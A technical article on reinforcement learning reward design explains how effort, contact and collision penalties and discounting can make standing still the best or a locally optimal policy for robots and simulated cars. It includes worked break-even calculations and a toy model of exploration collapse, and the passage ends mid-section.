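# Action, effort and collision penalties that make doing nothing the best policy a learner can find

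## Rewards, penalties and the policy of doing nothing

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a formula turns the result into a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers use it to teach robots to walk, handle objects and drive. They usually write the reward formula by hand. It adds points for progress and often subtracts points for energy use, rough motion and collisions. Sometimes these penalties lead the robot to learn not to move at all.

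Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem in *RMA* with a simulated A1, a 12-kilogram four-legged robot from Unitree. Their reward has ten terms. One rewards forward speed, up to 0.35 metres per second. The other nine penalise drifting sideways or turning, mechanical work, sudden changes in the force on the feet, sudden changes in the torque (turning force) at the joints, large commands, fast joint movement, tilting, bouncing and slipping feet. When the team trained with all ten terms at full strength from the start, the robot "learns to stay in place", which they attribute to the penalties on joint movement. A robot at top speed receives 7 points a step from the forward term (0.35 times a weight of 20). A robot that cannot walk yet receives very little of that and is penalised for every movement, while one that stands still receives almost no reward or penalty. The team got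 the robot to walk by starting with very small penalties and raising them gradually.

### The basic terms

The program that learns is the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. A policy is the rule that picks the agent's action in each situation. In current robotics it is usually a neural network that takes in sensor readings and outputs motor commands, 100 times a second on the A1. An episode is one run from start to finish, for example until the robot falls or time runs out. The agent collects a reward at every step, and the return is the sum of those rewards over the episode. Training aims to find the optimal policy, which OpenAI's tutorial *Part 1* defines as the one with the highest expected return.

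Most algorithms count later rewards for less. They multiply a reward that lies $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1:

$$R = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 per cent of its undiscounted value. A controller that acts 100 times a second takes those steps in one second, so a penalty now outweighs an equal reward for progress a second later.

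An agent cannot learn about actions it never tries, so training has to include exploration. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for walking robots, the agent explores by choosing actions at random, using probabilities set by the policy. PPO, a policy gradient method, compares how well each sampled action turned out with the average for that situation. It then adjusts the network slightly to make better-than-average actions more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely. For this comparison, many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate future return. According to OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a page of the same tutorial, the policy typically becomes less random during training, which can trap it in a local optimum, a policy that beats its near neighbours but is not the best available.

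### Why designers add penalties

Penalties can freeze a robot, but leaving them out works badly on real hardware. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) report that an agent optimising for the task alone often flips its motors between extreme values at high frequency, a pattern engineers call bang-bang control. This can be the highest-scoring policy in simulation, but on a real machine it wastes energy, makes the structure vibrate and wears out parts.

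Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 51-centimetre humanoid to play one-against-one soccer, but its gaits and kicks stressed the knees so much that gears failed. They added a penalty on torque peaks above 5 newton-metres and a reward for staying upright. The robots then rarely broke a knee gear, and they still scored goals. Wear also matters outside robotics. Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026), in *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that smoother policies for heating and ventilation cut equipment switching by 60 per cent.

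Penalties also keep the agent away from conditions in which the simulation may no longer match the real robot, such as very large torques, joint speeds near the motor's limit and joint angles near their stops. *Agile But Safe* (2024), a project on fast four-legged running, has a table with a reason for each of its penalties, and several of the reasons concern this mismatch rather than wear.

The penalties in use fall into three families. Effort and smoothness penalties increase with torque, power, joint speed and abrupt changes in commands. The reward in *Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots* (2024), a typical example, subtracts the squared torque at every joint, the squared joint speeds and accelerations, and the squared change in each joint's target position from one step to the next. These penalties apply at every step and are usually small.

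Contact-force penalties increase with how hard the robot touches things. One example is the A1's ground-impact term, which squares the change in force at the feet. *FT-WBC* (2026), a project on legged robots that also handle objects, shapes both the force and the velocity of contact.

Collision and safety penalties punish events the designer does not want at all, and they tend to be large. In *Training and Simulation of Quadrupedal Robot in Adaptive Stair Climbing and Descending* (2026), which concerns a robot for indoor firefighting, the agent loses 8 points when its body, head, hip or thigh touches the ground or an obstacle. It loses only 0.2 when a calf does, because mild contact there is acceptable. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues put a weight of −100 on a termination term that applies when the robot tips too far, moves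 far too fast or hits itself.

All three families enter the reward in the same way:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \sum_i w_i c_i$$

Here $r_{\text{task}}$ is the task reward, which the agent receives for doing what the designer wants. Each $c_i$ is a cost, and $w_i$ is its penalty weight. Bohez and colleagues point out that each ratio of reward to cost has its own optimal policy, and that the ratio that produces the desired behaviour can be difficult to find. Haarnoja and colleagues chose their weights by an extensive search. For some weights, the optimal policy may be to do nothing.

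### Two hills

A do-nothing policy stays still, or stays where no penalty can occur, and so gives up the task reward. Examples are a car that never pulls out of its parking space and a robot hand that never touches the object. The return a do-nothing policy earns is the inert return, and training will favour acting only if acting earns more than this.

The return from doing nothing is about zero for the A1, but a standing robot is usually penalised for the torque that holds it up, and some formulas give it a positive reward. Jeon and colleagues reward their humanoid for matching a commanded velocity, with a term equal to 10 times $\exp(-\text{error}^2/0.5)$. If the command is half a metre per second, a robot that stands still gets about 6 of the 10 points. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) describes a reward term meant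 to stop the robot from staying in place and earning full marks for planted feet, no slipping and smooth motion. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) adds a small penalty for waiting far from the target, because its task reward arrives only at the end of the episode, while the other penalties apply throughout and grow when the robot walks.

Policies can be pictured along a line, with idle ones on the left, clumsy movers in the middle and skilled movers on the right. The height of the ground at each point is that policy's return. The idle end is a hill. To its right the ground drops, because a clumsy robot is penalized for moving and makes little progress. The ground then rises to a second hill, where the skilled policies are. On the way up it passes the break-even point, where acting earns the same return as doing nothing.

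Suppose the second hill is lower than the first. Then doing nothing is a global do-nothing optimum: no policy scores higher, and the reward itself is at fault. If the second hill is higher, doing nothing is a local do-nothing optimum. A better policy exists, but small changes to the do-nothing policy all score worse or no better. A policy gradient method moves in small steps towards higher ground, so from the top of the left-hand hill it has nowhere to go. In symbols, let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ and $J_0$ the inert return. In the global case $J(\pi) \le J_0$ for every policy. In the local case the inequality holds for all policies close to doing nothing and fails somewhere further away. (The picture is a simplification. A real network has thousands of adjustable numbers or more, so there may be routes around the valley that a line cannot show.)

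The robot looks equally motionless whether doing nothing is a global or a local optimum, but the remedies differ. If it is a global optimum, the designer has to change the reward, because a better learning algorithm would only find the idle policy more reliably. If it is only a local optimum, the reward may be fine, and a different path through training may be enough. One such path is a penalty schedule, which changes the penalty weights during training. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, raise a smoothness penalty linearly so that the policy can learn rewarding behaviour first. Another path is to start from existing skills, as Haarnoja and colleagues did by training getting up and scoring separately before combining them. Without that step, their robot either rolled on the ground or stood upright and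 never learned to score, depending on the set-up.

A designer can tell which case applies by comparing the policies' returns under the full reward. Seeing a robot walk after a gradual schedule is not enough, because its return may still be lower than that of doing nothing. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) reports such a comparison for four simulated manipulation tasks, with a quarter of the reward weight on behaviour terms such as jerk and effort. Compared with training on the full reward from the start, training on the task reward first and adding the other terms later raised the success rate from 62.1 to 97.6 per cent and the average full reward from 0.282 to 0.349. Better policies therefore existed under the same reward, and ordinary training had missed them.

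Those are averages over three runs per setting, and a success rate does not distinguish arms that stayed still from arms that failed in some other way. Freitag and colleagues also found environments where their method lowered the average full reward. They say this happens mostly where the task reward is low and the agent exploits the behaviour terms without learning the task. An agent would act roughly this way if ignoring the task were the global optimum, but a poor training run could produce the same result.

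Newer systems still have this problem. In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), policies trained from scratch on stepping stones and balance beams tend to stop in front of the obstacle to avoid falling.

### Why the shaping guarantee does not cover penalties

Designers do have one way to add reward terms without any risk of changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a difference of potentials is always safe in this sense. A potential $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state of the environment, such as closeness to a goal. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

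$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short derivation. In the discounted sum of these terms over an episode, every intermediate potential appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, leaving $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. The starting state $s_0$ does not depend on the policy. If the potential is bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, the term for the final state $s_T$ approaches zero as the episode gets longer, so in the limit every policy's return shifts by the same amount.

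An effort penalty does not cancel the way a potential term does. If a robot swings a leg forward and then back to exactly where it was, the potential term sums to zero, ignoring discounting, but the torque penalty subtracts reward for both swings. Collision penalties don't cancel either, so the firefighting robot does not get its 8 points back when it steps away from the wall. These penalties fall mostly on active policies, which lowers their returns relative to those of idle ones. Designers want this to some extent, because a penalty that left the ranking of policies unchanged could not make a smooth gait score higher than a violent one.

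Ng and colleagues also proved that, conversely, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer can assume more about the task. A modest torque penalty can still leave walking as the best policy and merely favour a gentler walk. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, so the designer has to check the weights case by case.

Later researchers extended potentials to depend on the action as well as the state. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the added term then biases the estimated value of each action by a different amount, and the agent has to correct for that bias when it chooses. If an effort cost were brought under the guarantee this way, the correction would remove the preference for low effort that the designer wanted.

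When Jeon and colleagues built their humanoid's reward, they likewise rewrote the terms for orientation, body height and joint symmetry as potentials and kept torque and action rate as ordinary penalties. The potential terms sped up learning only marginally but were much less sensitive to their weights. Jeon and colleagues add that the theorem concerns the optimal policy, which a practical algorithm may not reach in reasonable time.

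## When standing still really is the highest-scoring policy

A designer can usually calculate the return from doing nothing by hand, because a parked car or a motionless robot does the same thing at every step. The return from acting is harder to predict, since it depends on how skilled the agent becomes. It is easier to calculate how skilled the agent would have to be to match the return from doing nothing, and then to check whether any policy could be that skilled.

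### The break-even distance for driving

Suppose a car earns $b$ points per kilometre and loses $P$ points when it crashes, which ends the episode. A parked car earns 0. If the car covers $d$ kilometres per collision on average, it earns $bd$ points for progress for every $P$ points it loses, so driving beats parking only if

$$d > \frac{P}{b}$$

A driver that earns 10 points per kilometre and loses 50 per collision breaks even at 5 kilometres per collision. A beginner that crashes after 30 metres scores 0.3 − 50 = −49.7, so it would do much better to park and score 0. A driver that averages 20 kilometres between collisions earns 200 − 50 = 150 points over each 20 kilometres. Parking is therefore globally optimal only if no policy can average more than 5 kilometres between collisions, regardless of the beginner's score.

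If every kilometre carries the same risk, the length of the route doesn't affect whether the expected return is positive or negative. On a route of $L$ kilometres, the chance of a crash before the end is $1 - e^{-L/d}$, and the expected distance is $d$ times that chance. The expected return is $(1 - e^{-L/d})(bd - P)$, which is positive only when $d$ exceeds $P/b$.

### Break-even distances in published rewards

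Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, did this kind of calculation for rewards that other researchers had used to train simulated cars. They reviewed 19 publications and examined ten closely. For each of the nine whose rewards allowed it, they estimated the return of three trips: one that reaches the destination, one that goes well until a crash halfway, and one in which the car never leaves its parking space.

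Seven of the nine rewards gave the trip that ends in a crash a higher score than staying parked. One of them, which came with the open-source driving simulator CARLA, gives 1 point per metre and deducts 0.00002 points for complete collision damage and 2 points for ending up entirely in the wrong lane. On a one-kilometre route, Knox and colleagues estimate 501 points for the trip that ends in a crash and 0 for staying parked. By the formula above, driving under this reward scores the same as staying parked if the car collides about once every two metres.

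The other two rewards ranked the trips correctly, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk each would accept. They looked for the success probability $p$ at which driving and parking have the same expected return $G$:

$$G_{\text{idle}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

They call this the indifference point. At that point the car completes $p/(1-p)$ trips for each trip that ends in a crash, and the failed trip covers half the route. The distance per collision is therefore $p/(1-p) + 0.5$ route lengths.

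In 2018, Isele and colleagues published a reward for crossing intersections that deducts 0.01 points per step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. A car that waits out the 20-second time limit scores −1, a successful crossing scores 0.8 and a crash halfway scores −10.1. Driving and waiting have the same expected score when the probability of crossing safely is $p = 9.1/10.9$, or about 0.83. The route is only about 20 metres long, so driving breaks even at one collision every 0.11 kilometres. The step penalty helps to keep this distance short by lowering the score for waiting from 0 to −1.

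The other reward, from Cai and colleagues' LeTS-Drive (2019), was the strictest of the nine and breaks even at one crash per 1.02 kilometres. It would still favour driving for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. (The appendix gives the crash return as −515.71, which omits the speed-dependent part of the penalty. The 1.02 figure matches a crash return of about −2,342.)

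They conclude that researchers should compare returns like these before training, to catch rewards that favour dangerous driving. Their calculations show how each reward ranks idealised trips, not how the trained cars drove. The calculations also leave out discounting, which nearly all the original projects used in training, and assume a one-kilometre route where the real length was unknown. A gap as wide as 501 to 0 can withstand large errors in those assumptions, but the distances of 0.11 and 1.02 kilometres are proportional to the assumed route length.

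Parking was far from optimal under most of these rewards. But designers have a reason to keep collision penalties low, because with a large penalty the agent may correctly learn that it drives too badly to be on the road, and then learn nothing more, as has happened with some agents in CARLA. If the standard were 2,000 kilometres per collision, about the level of the drunk teenagers, a reward of 10 points per kilometre would require a collision penalty of 20,000 points. The beginner that crashes after 30 metres would score about −20,000.

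Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but don't think it justifies a lenient reward. They argue that the reward defines the task and shouldn't depend on how well the agent currently drives. They suggest starting training from a sufficiently good policy, or starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

### Bounds on penalty weights

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner point out in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that a collision penalty is hard to interpret apart from the rest of the reward. They add that a car's risk rises as soon as it starts moving, so the reward has to increase with progress.

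The same applies when a reward consists entirely of penalties. In *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019), Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos penalise a simulated motorway car for collisions (weight 20), for getting too close to other vehicles (weight 1) and for the squared difference between its speed and the desired speed (weight 0.5). They add small penalties for acceleration and lane changes. They warn that a small speed weight can make the car drive very slowly or even stay still.

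With an illustrative desired speed of 20 metres per second and one decision per second, as in their set-up, a stationary car loses 0.5 × 20² = 200 points a second. That is ten times the collision penalty, so standing still is a very poor policy. With a speed weight of 0.0001, the car would lose only 0.04 points a second. Ignoring the smaller terms, driving would then score higher than standing still only if the car went more than 500 seconds, or 10 kilometres, between collisions.

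Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, derive explicit bounds for tasks where agents must reach a goal, avoid forbidden states such as collisions, and use little effort. In their reward, reaching the goal earns $\alpha$ points, entering a forbidden state costs $\lambda$ points and ends the episode, and each unit of effort costs $m$ points. Let $\tau$ be the most effort that a policy which always succeeds can need, over all starting positions. Their theorem requires

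$$\lambda > \alpha \qquad \text{and} \qquad m < \frac{\alpha}{\tau}$$

and no extra reward for merely approaching the goal. Under these conditions, the highest-scoring policy is also the one that solves the original task with the least effort.

Keeping $m$ below $\alpha/\tau$ guarantees that a successful run scores higher than standing still, because success earns at least $\alpha - m\tau$ and standing still earns 0. The condition on $\lambda$ means that a run that reaches the goal and causes a collision in the same step still loses points.

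In one experiment, three agents had to cover three landmarks without getting too close to one another. They earned 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 0.12 for each move. Even if all three moved on all 25 allowed steps, they would lose only 9 points, so reaching the goal always scored higher than standing still.

The theorem covers only systems without noise. If a well-trained agent still collides with probability $q$, its expected return before effort costs is $\alpha(1-q) - \lambda q$. With $\alpha = 10$ and the penalty of 10.5 that Ni and colleagues used, acting beats doing nothing as long as $q$ is below 49 per cent. A penalty of 105 also satisfies the theorem's condition, but it lowers the limit on $q$ to about 9 per cent, so doing nothing would be the global optimum for any agent that could not get its collision rate below that.

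This seems to conflict with *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021), which proves that some finite penalty for failure always makes the optimal policy safe, and that larger penalties do not harm optimality. The two results are compatible because a policy that never fails never incurs the penalty, so raising it leaves that policy's return unchanged. On a public road, however, every moving car has some risk of a collision, so a larger penalty lowers the return of driving relative to staying parked.

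Other theoretical work asks how large a safety penalty has to be. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers an agent that stays in a failed state for ever and loses $C$ points at every step there. Its bound is

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest rewards per step, and $H^*$ is the number of steps within which an agent that can no longer avoid failure will fail. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and $H^* = 100$, $C$ must exceed about 1.73 points per step. The proof makes sure that earning the smallest reward for ever beats earning the largest reward until a failure. A penalty of this size therefore puts even a completely idle safe policy ahead of a productive unsafe one.

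*ROSARL* (2023) identifies the threshold beyond which a penalty guarantees that optimal policies minimise the probability of reaching an unsafe state. In its test problem, the threshold depends on how much randomness interferes with the agent's control. But a parked car also minimises the probability of a collision, so a designer who wants the car to drive needs an upper limit on the penalty too. In the driving formula, that limit is $b$ times the longest distance per collision that any policy can achieve.

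### How discounting can change the answer

A task can be worth doing when all rewards count equally and not worth doing once later rewards count for less. Suppose a goal is worth $G = 100$ points, lies $n = 200$ steps away, and costs $c = 0.2$ points per step to reach. Without discounting the agent gains 100 − 40 = 60 points. With a discount factor $\gamma$ the return is

$$\gamma^{n}G - c\,\frac{1-\gamma^{n}}{1-\gamma}$$

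| Discount factor | Value of the goal at the start | Total cost of the steps | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 100 | 40 | +60 |
| 0.999 | 81.9 | 36.3 | +46 |
| 0.99 | 13.4 | 17.3 | −3.9 |
| 0.97 | 0.2 | 6.7 | −6.4 |

Doing nothing earns 0, which is more than going to the goal earns with a discount factor of 0.99, but less than it earns with 0.999. The best policy changes just below 0.992. Discounting reduces the penalties only a little because they begin at the first step, but it removes most of the goal reward's value because that reward comes at the end.

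*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an even smaller example, with positions numbered 0 to 5 and the goal at 5. The agent can reach the goal in five steps with costs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, or keep moving without ever reaching it at a cost of 1 per step. Without discounting, the total cost of avoiding the goal grows without limit. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total cost is 10 for avoiding the goal forever and about 11.4 for reaching it, so the optimal policy never reaches the goal. With a discount factor of 0.95, the totals are 20 and about 13.1, so the optimal policy reaches it.

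Discount factors of this size are normal in robotics. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, trained simulated walking robots with two algorithms, PPO at a discount factor of 0.99 and soft actor-critic at 0.97. Each step lasted 0.02 seconds, so a goal 200 steps away would be four seconds off. Despite its lower discount factor, soft actor-critic matched PPO on the four-legged robots and did better on the humanoids. The robots earned reward at every step for following a speed command, so progress and penalties arrived together and discounting shrank both. Similarly, the discount factor doesn't affect the break-even distance for driving if the car moves at a steady speed with a constant risk of crashing.

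Raising the discount factor can also make learning harder. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, a 2021 comparison, notes that a lower factor is likely to help learning algorithms when rewards are rare, but that below a critical value the policy with the highest discounted return may no longer be the best one in the long run. Knox and colleagues treat the undiscounted return as the proper definition of an episodic task, and discounting as an aid to learning. A designer can calculate both returns for acting and for doing nothing. If acting has the higher return only without discounting, then discounting makes doing nothing optimal.

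### Reward that a stationary robot earns

Other walking rewards give a stationary robot partial credit, as Jeon and colleagues' does. Sabatini and colleagues use two terms of this kind. For the four-legged ANYmal robot, the first is

$$1.0 \times \exp\left(-\frac{\text{speed error}^2}{0.25}\right)$$

and the second has the same form for turning speed, with a weight of 0.5. A robot that follows its commands perfectly gets 1.5 points per step.

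If the robot is commanded to walk straight ahead at half a metre per second but stands still, its speed error is 0.5, so the first term is $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. It also gets the full 0.5 for not turning, as commanded. The total is 0.87 points, or 58 per cent of the maximum. Standing still gets 85 per cent of the maximum at a commanded speed of a quarter of a metre per second, and 35 per cent at one metre per second.

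In the half-metre case, perfect walking therefore adds only 0.63 points per step, so it beats standing still only if it adds less than 0.63 points in penalties. The ANYmal reward's weight on squared torque is small enough to make this easy. At a weight of 0.00001, the torque penalty alone would cancel the gain only if walking added more than 70 newton-metres at each of the 12 joints at the same time. With a weight a hundred times larger, about 7 newton-metres per joint would cancel it.

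Partial credit also makes risky moves less attractive. In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, the humanoid gets up to 2 points per step for matching the commanded speed, up to 2 for matching the turning speed and up to 1.1 for staying upright. If it stops in front of an obstacle, facing the right way, it keeps at least 3.1 of the 5.1 points, which work much like a survival bonus. Suppose an attempt to cross either ends in an immediate fall, which ends the episode, or lets the robot walk perfectly from then on. If we ignore penalties and discounting, trying to cross earns more on average than stopping only if the robot succeeds more than 61 per cent of the time.

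The developers report that with the ordinary tracking reward the robot never crossed the hardest terrain. They added 1.5 points per step for moving forward at between 0.3 and 1.5 times the commanded speed, a bonus that a stationary robot doesn't receive. In the same simplified calculation, the required success rate falls to 47 per cent. The calculation shows how the bonus changes the incentive, but the developers' result doesn't show whether stopping had been a global or a local optimum.

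Designers can also directly lower the return from standing still. *Agile But Safe* subtracts a stall penalty when the robot stands still away from its goal, but only if it is facing more than about 105 degrees away from it. In the driving reward of Toromanoff and colleagues (2020), a stationary car with a desired speed of 30 kilometres an hour gets a quarter of the maximum speed reward. Their system ends the episode when a car stands still for no good reason. Knox and colleagues assume this happens after ten seconds, which limits the parked car to 25 points. Without this rule, the parked car would collect 300 points in the two minutes a one-kilometre trip takes at 30 kilometres an hour, while a car making the trip would collect 1,200.

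### Two tests

A designer who lacks the estimates of effort and risk that these calculations need can get them from a simulator. The simplest test compares the do-nothing policy with a scripted moving one, such as a hand-written gait or a basic lane-following controller. Both run under the full reward, with the same commands, discount factor and rules for ending an episode.

If the scripted policy has a higher average return than doing nothing, then doing nothing is not globally optimal. A lower return is inconclusive, because a better gait might still outscore standing still. Proving that doing nothing is globally optimal requires an upper bound on the return of every policy. In the ANYmal example, one would have to show that every way of walking adds at least 0.63 points of penalties per step.

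The other test starts training from a policy that already moves well, with every penalty at full weight. If the agent keeps moving and its return stays above the return from doing nothing, the reward favours moving, and the difficulty is learning to move from scratch. If it keeps moving but its return is below that level, it is stuck in a local optimum, and doing nothing would score higher.

If the agent gradually stops moving, the reward may be the cause, but there are other explanations. A new critic may misjudge the starting policy and push it in the wrong direction. Exploration can also make a good walker stumble, which makes walking look worse than it is. Measuring the starting policy's return before training, with exploration switched off, helps distinguish these cases. If that return was higher than the return from standing still and the agent still ended up motionless, training went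 wrong, because it replaced a better policy with a worse one.

Ni and colleagues ran an experiment close to this one. Their three agents first learned to cover the landmarks without colliding. In the last stage of training, the team added a penalty for each move, and in one version made it ten times larger, at 1.2 points. Success still earned 10 points, so any run that needed more than eight moves in total from the three agents scored worse than standing still. The agents failed more often than with the smaller penalty, and Ni and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving had outweighed the reward for finishing. The arithmetic is consistent with this, but their failure rate combines collisions with incomplete coverage, so it doesn't show how many of the agents had stopped moving.

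## Why learners settle on doing nothing early in training

When doing nothing is only a local optimum, some policy that acts would score higher, but early in training, the small change that raises a learner's score most is often to do less.

Continuous Mountain Car, a standard test problem, shows how this happens. A car in a valley has an engine too weak to drive straight up the hill to the goal, so it has to roll back and forth to build up speed. The Gym documentation's *Mountain Car Continuous* page gives the reward as 100 points for reaching the goal, minus 0.1 times the square of the applied force at every step. The force lies between −1 and 1, and an episode ends after 999 steps. A car that pushed at full force on every step and reached the goal on the last one would score 100 − 99.9 = 0.1, which is still more than the 0 it would score by never moving.

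Reaching the goal always scores higher than doing nothing, but many algorithms learn to leave the car at the bottom. An older description of the problem, *MountainCarContinuous v0*, warns that an agent that doesn't reach the target soon enough "will figure out that it is better not to move". *GEP-PG* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) calls the reward deceptive. Until the car first reaches the goal, every push lowers the score, so the updates favour weaker pushes. In the paper's experiments, DDPG, a common algorithm that explores by adding random noise, failed on this problem. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019) also describes the energy penalty as a barrier to learning.

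The same sequence can occur in any task that penalizes action. At the start, the agent acts almost at random. An effort penalty applies to nearly every action, and a collision penalty applies often because the agent can't steer yet. The task reward is rare because earning it usually takes coordination, such as moving several joints in the right order. In the first batches of experience, actions therefore differ mainly in the size of their penalties.

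The update makes actions that incur smaller penalties more likely. Under an effort penalty, these are smaller movements, and under a collision penalty, they are slower movements or ones that stay away from obstacles. Such actions earn the task reward even less often, so the next batch contains less of it and the penalties have more influence on the next update.

### A toy model

A made-up example with a single action makes it possible to calculate when this happens. In each episode the agent picks one number $a$ from a normal distribution with mean $\mu = 0$ and spread (standard deviation) $\sigma = 1$. It receives 10 points if the number exceeds 3, and pays $c$ times the square of the number. Training can change both the mean and the spread. The expected return is

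$$J = 10\,P(a > 3) - c\,(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$$

With $c = 0.1$, the best policy always picks a number just above 3 and earns about 10 − 0.9 = 9.1 points. Doing nothing, which means always picking 0, earns 0 and would be the global optimum only if $c$ were above 10/9, or about 1.11.

The beginner exceeds 3 in only 0.135 per cent of its attempts, so a batch of 100 attempts has a $0.99865^{100}$, or 87 per cent, chance of containing no reward. The beginner's average return per attempt is 0.0135 in reward minus 0.1 in penalties, or about −0.09.

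With the mean at zero, the slope of the expected return as the spread changes is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \sigma} = \frac{30}{\sigma^2}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{3}{\sigma}\right) - 2c\sigma$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve. At a spread of 1 this comes to about $0.133 - 2c$. With $c = 0.1$ the slope is −0.067, so the average update narrows the spread. The reward then becomes much rarer, while the pull from the cost weakens only slightly:

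| Spread | How often an action earns the reward | Push to widen, from the reward | Push to narrow, from the cost ($c = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 in 741 | 0.133 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 1 in 11,300 | 0.017 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.0001 | 0.12 |

The spread shrinks towards zero. The mean rises at first, because the rare rewards all come from large positive numbers, but it reaches only about 0.05 before the rewards stop and the penalty pulls it back. The average return rises from −0.09 to 0 during this process, so a designer who watches only the training curve will see steady improvement.

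With $c = 0.03$ the slope is +0.073, and the opposite happens. The spread widens, rewards become more common, and the policy ends up picking numbers just above 3. It does so even though it also starts out worse than doing nothing, with an average return of about −0.02. The outcome depends on whether the average return rises or falls as the spread widens from its starting value. If the mean stays at zero, the return falls until the spread reaches about 0.89 for $c = 0.03$, or about 1.08 for $c = 0.1$, and then starts to rise. A starting spread of 1 is above the first threshold but below the second. With a starting spread of 1.2, the policy would avoid settling on doing nothing even at $c = 0.1$.

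Once the agent has learned to act, the higher penalty does not drive it back to doing nothing. Suppose its actions have a mean of 3.5 and a spread of 0.2, so it earns the reward 99.4 per cent of the time. Raising $c$ from 0.03 to 0.1 lowers its return from 9.57 to 8.71, which is still far above zero. Moving the mean slightly towards zero would lose more reward than it saved in penalties. Penalty schedules rely on this difference between early and later training.

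However, the updates have to stay small. In *Zero Collapse* (2026), an agent learned to bid in a simulated auction, starting with bids around 10 when anything above 5 would win. At a learning rate (the size of the updates) of $10^{-8}$, all three runs improved and then dropped to almost no reward for the rest of training. At $10^{-7}$, the collapse came much earlier. At $10^{-9}$, the agent did not collapse within 500 rounds, but it learned slowly and might have failed later. In the toy model, too, if one large update moved the mean from 3.5 to 2 with a spread of 0.2, only one action in 3.5 million would earn the reward.

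The slopes above are averages over many possible batches, so luck also affects the outcome. A single rewarded action in a batch of 100 adds about 1 to the estimated slope, five times what the penalty subtracts on average at $c = 0.1$. One lucky batch early in training can therefore prevent a collapse that would usually happen, though luck matters less with larger batches.

### Random actions that never find the reward

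The shape of the action distribution affects how often a learner finds the reward early in training. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Continuous Control Robotics via Heavy-Tailed Policies* (2022) points out that a policy based on the normal distribution mostly takes actions close to its mean, which limits exploration when rewards are rare. A Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and fatter tails. In the toy model, a Laplace distribution with the same spread would exceed 3 in 0.72 per cent of attempts, five times as often as the normal distribution, for the same average penalty.

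When a task takes a series of actions, it also matters how long the agent holds each one. An agent that picks left or right at random on every step will push the same way for ten steps only about once in 512 tries, while one that holds each random push for ten steps will always do so. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026) reports that random full-force pushes, each held for ten steps, brought the mountain car to the goal region in 72 per cent of episodes before the agent had learned anything.

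*Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (2017) tested a mountain car and a pole-balancing task that gave no reward until the agent had made significant progress. Agents with noise added to their actions never found any reward in either task, even when the noise was similar from one step to the next. Agents with noise added to the weights of their policy networks did find reward, and they learned both tasks. Colas and colleagues first collected a wide range of behaviours without using the reward to guide the search, then trained DDPG on the results.

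Exploration can also shrink when actions carry no penalty. *Switching Isotropic and Directional Exploration with Parameter Space Noise* (2018) examines a method that adjusts the spread of its noise to match the noise samples with the highest reward. If every sample gets zero reward, all count equally. Most are small, so each adjustment narrows the spread, and after a few rounds the policy barely varies.

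*Action Guidance* (2020) found that agents in a strategy game sometimes failed to learn, and suggested that too many updates on episodes without reward had made the policy settle too early. Its remedy was to skip the update whenever a batch contained no reward. In the toy model with $c = 0.1$, this would skip 87 per cent of the updates, and the remaining updates would on average widen the spread. The agent would also ignore most of the evidence about costs, so if the costs mattered, the designer would have to bring the skipped batches back later.

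### A controlled test of a small penalty

In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) tested the effect of changing only the penalty. Their agent had to cross a grid along an invisible path. It could see its own position and the goal, and a step off the path sent it back to the start. The path stayed the same for the 128 steps of an episode but changed between episodes, so the agent had to find it by trial and error and remember it.

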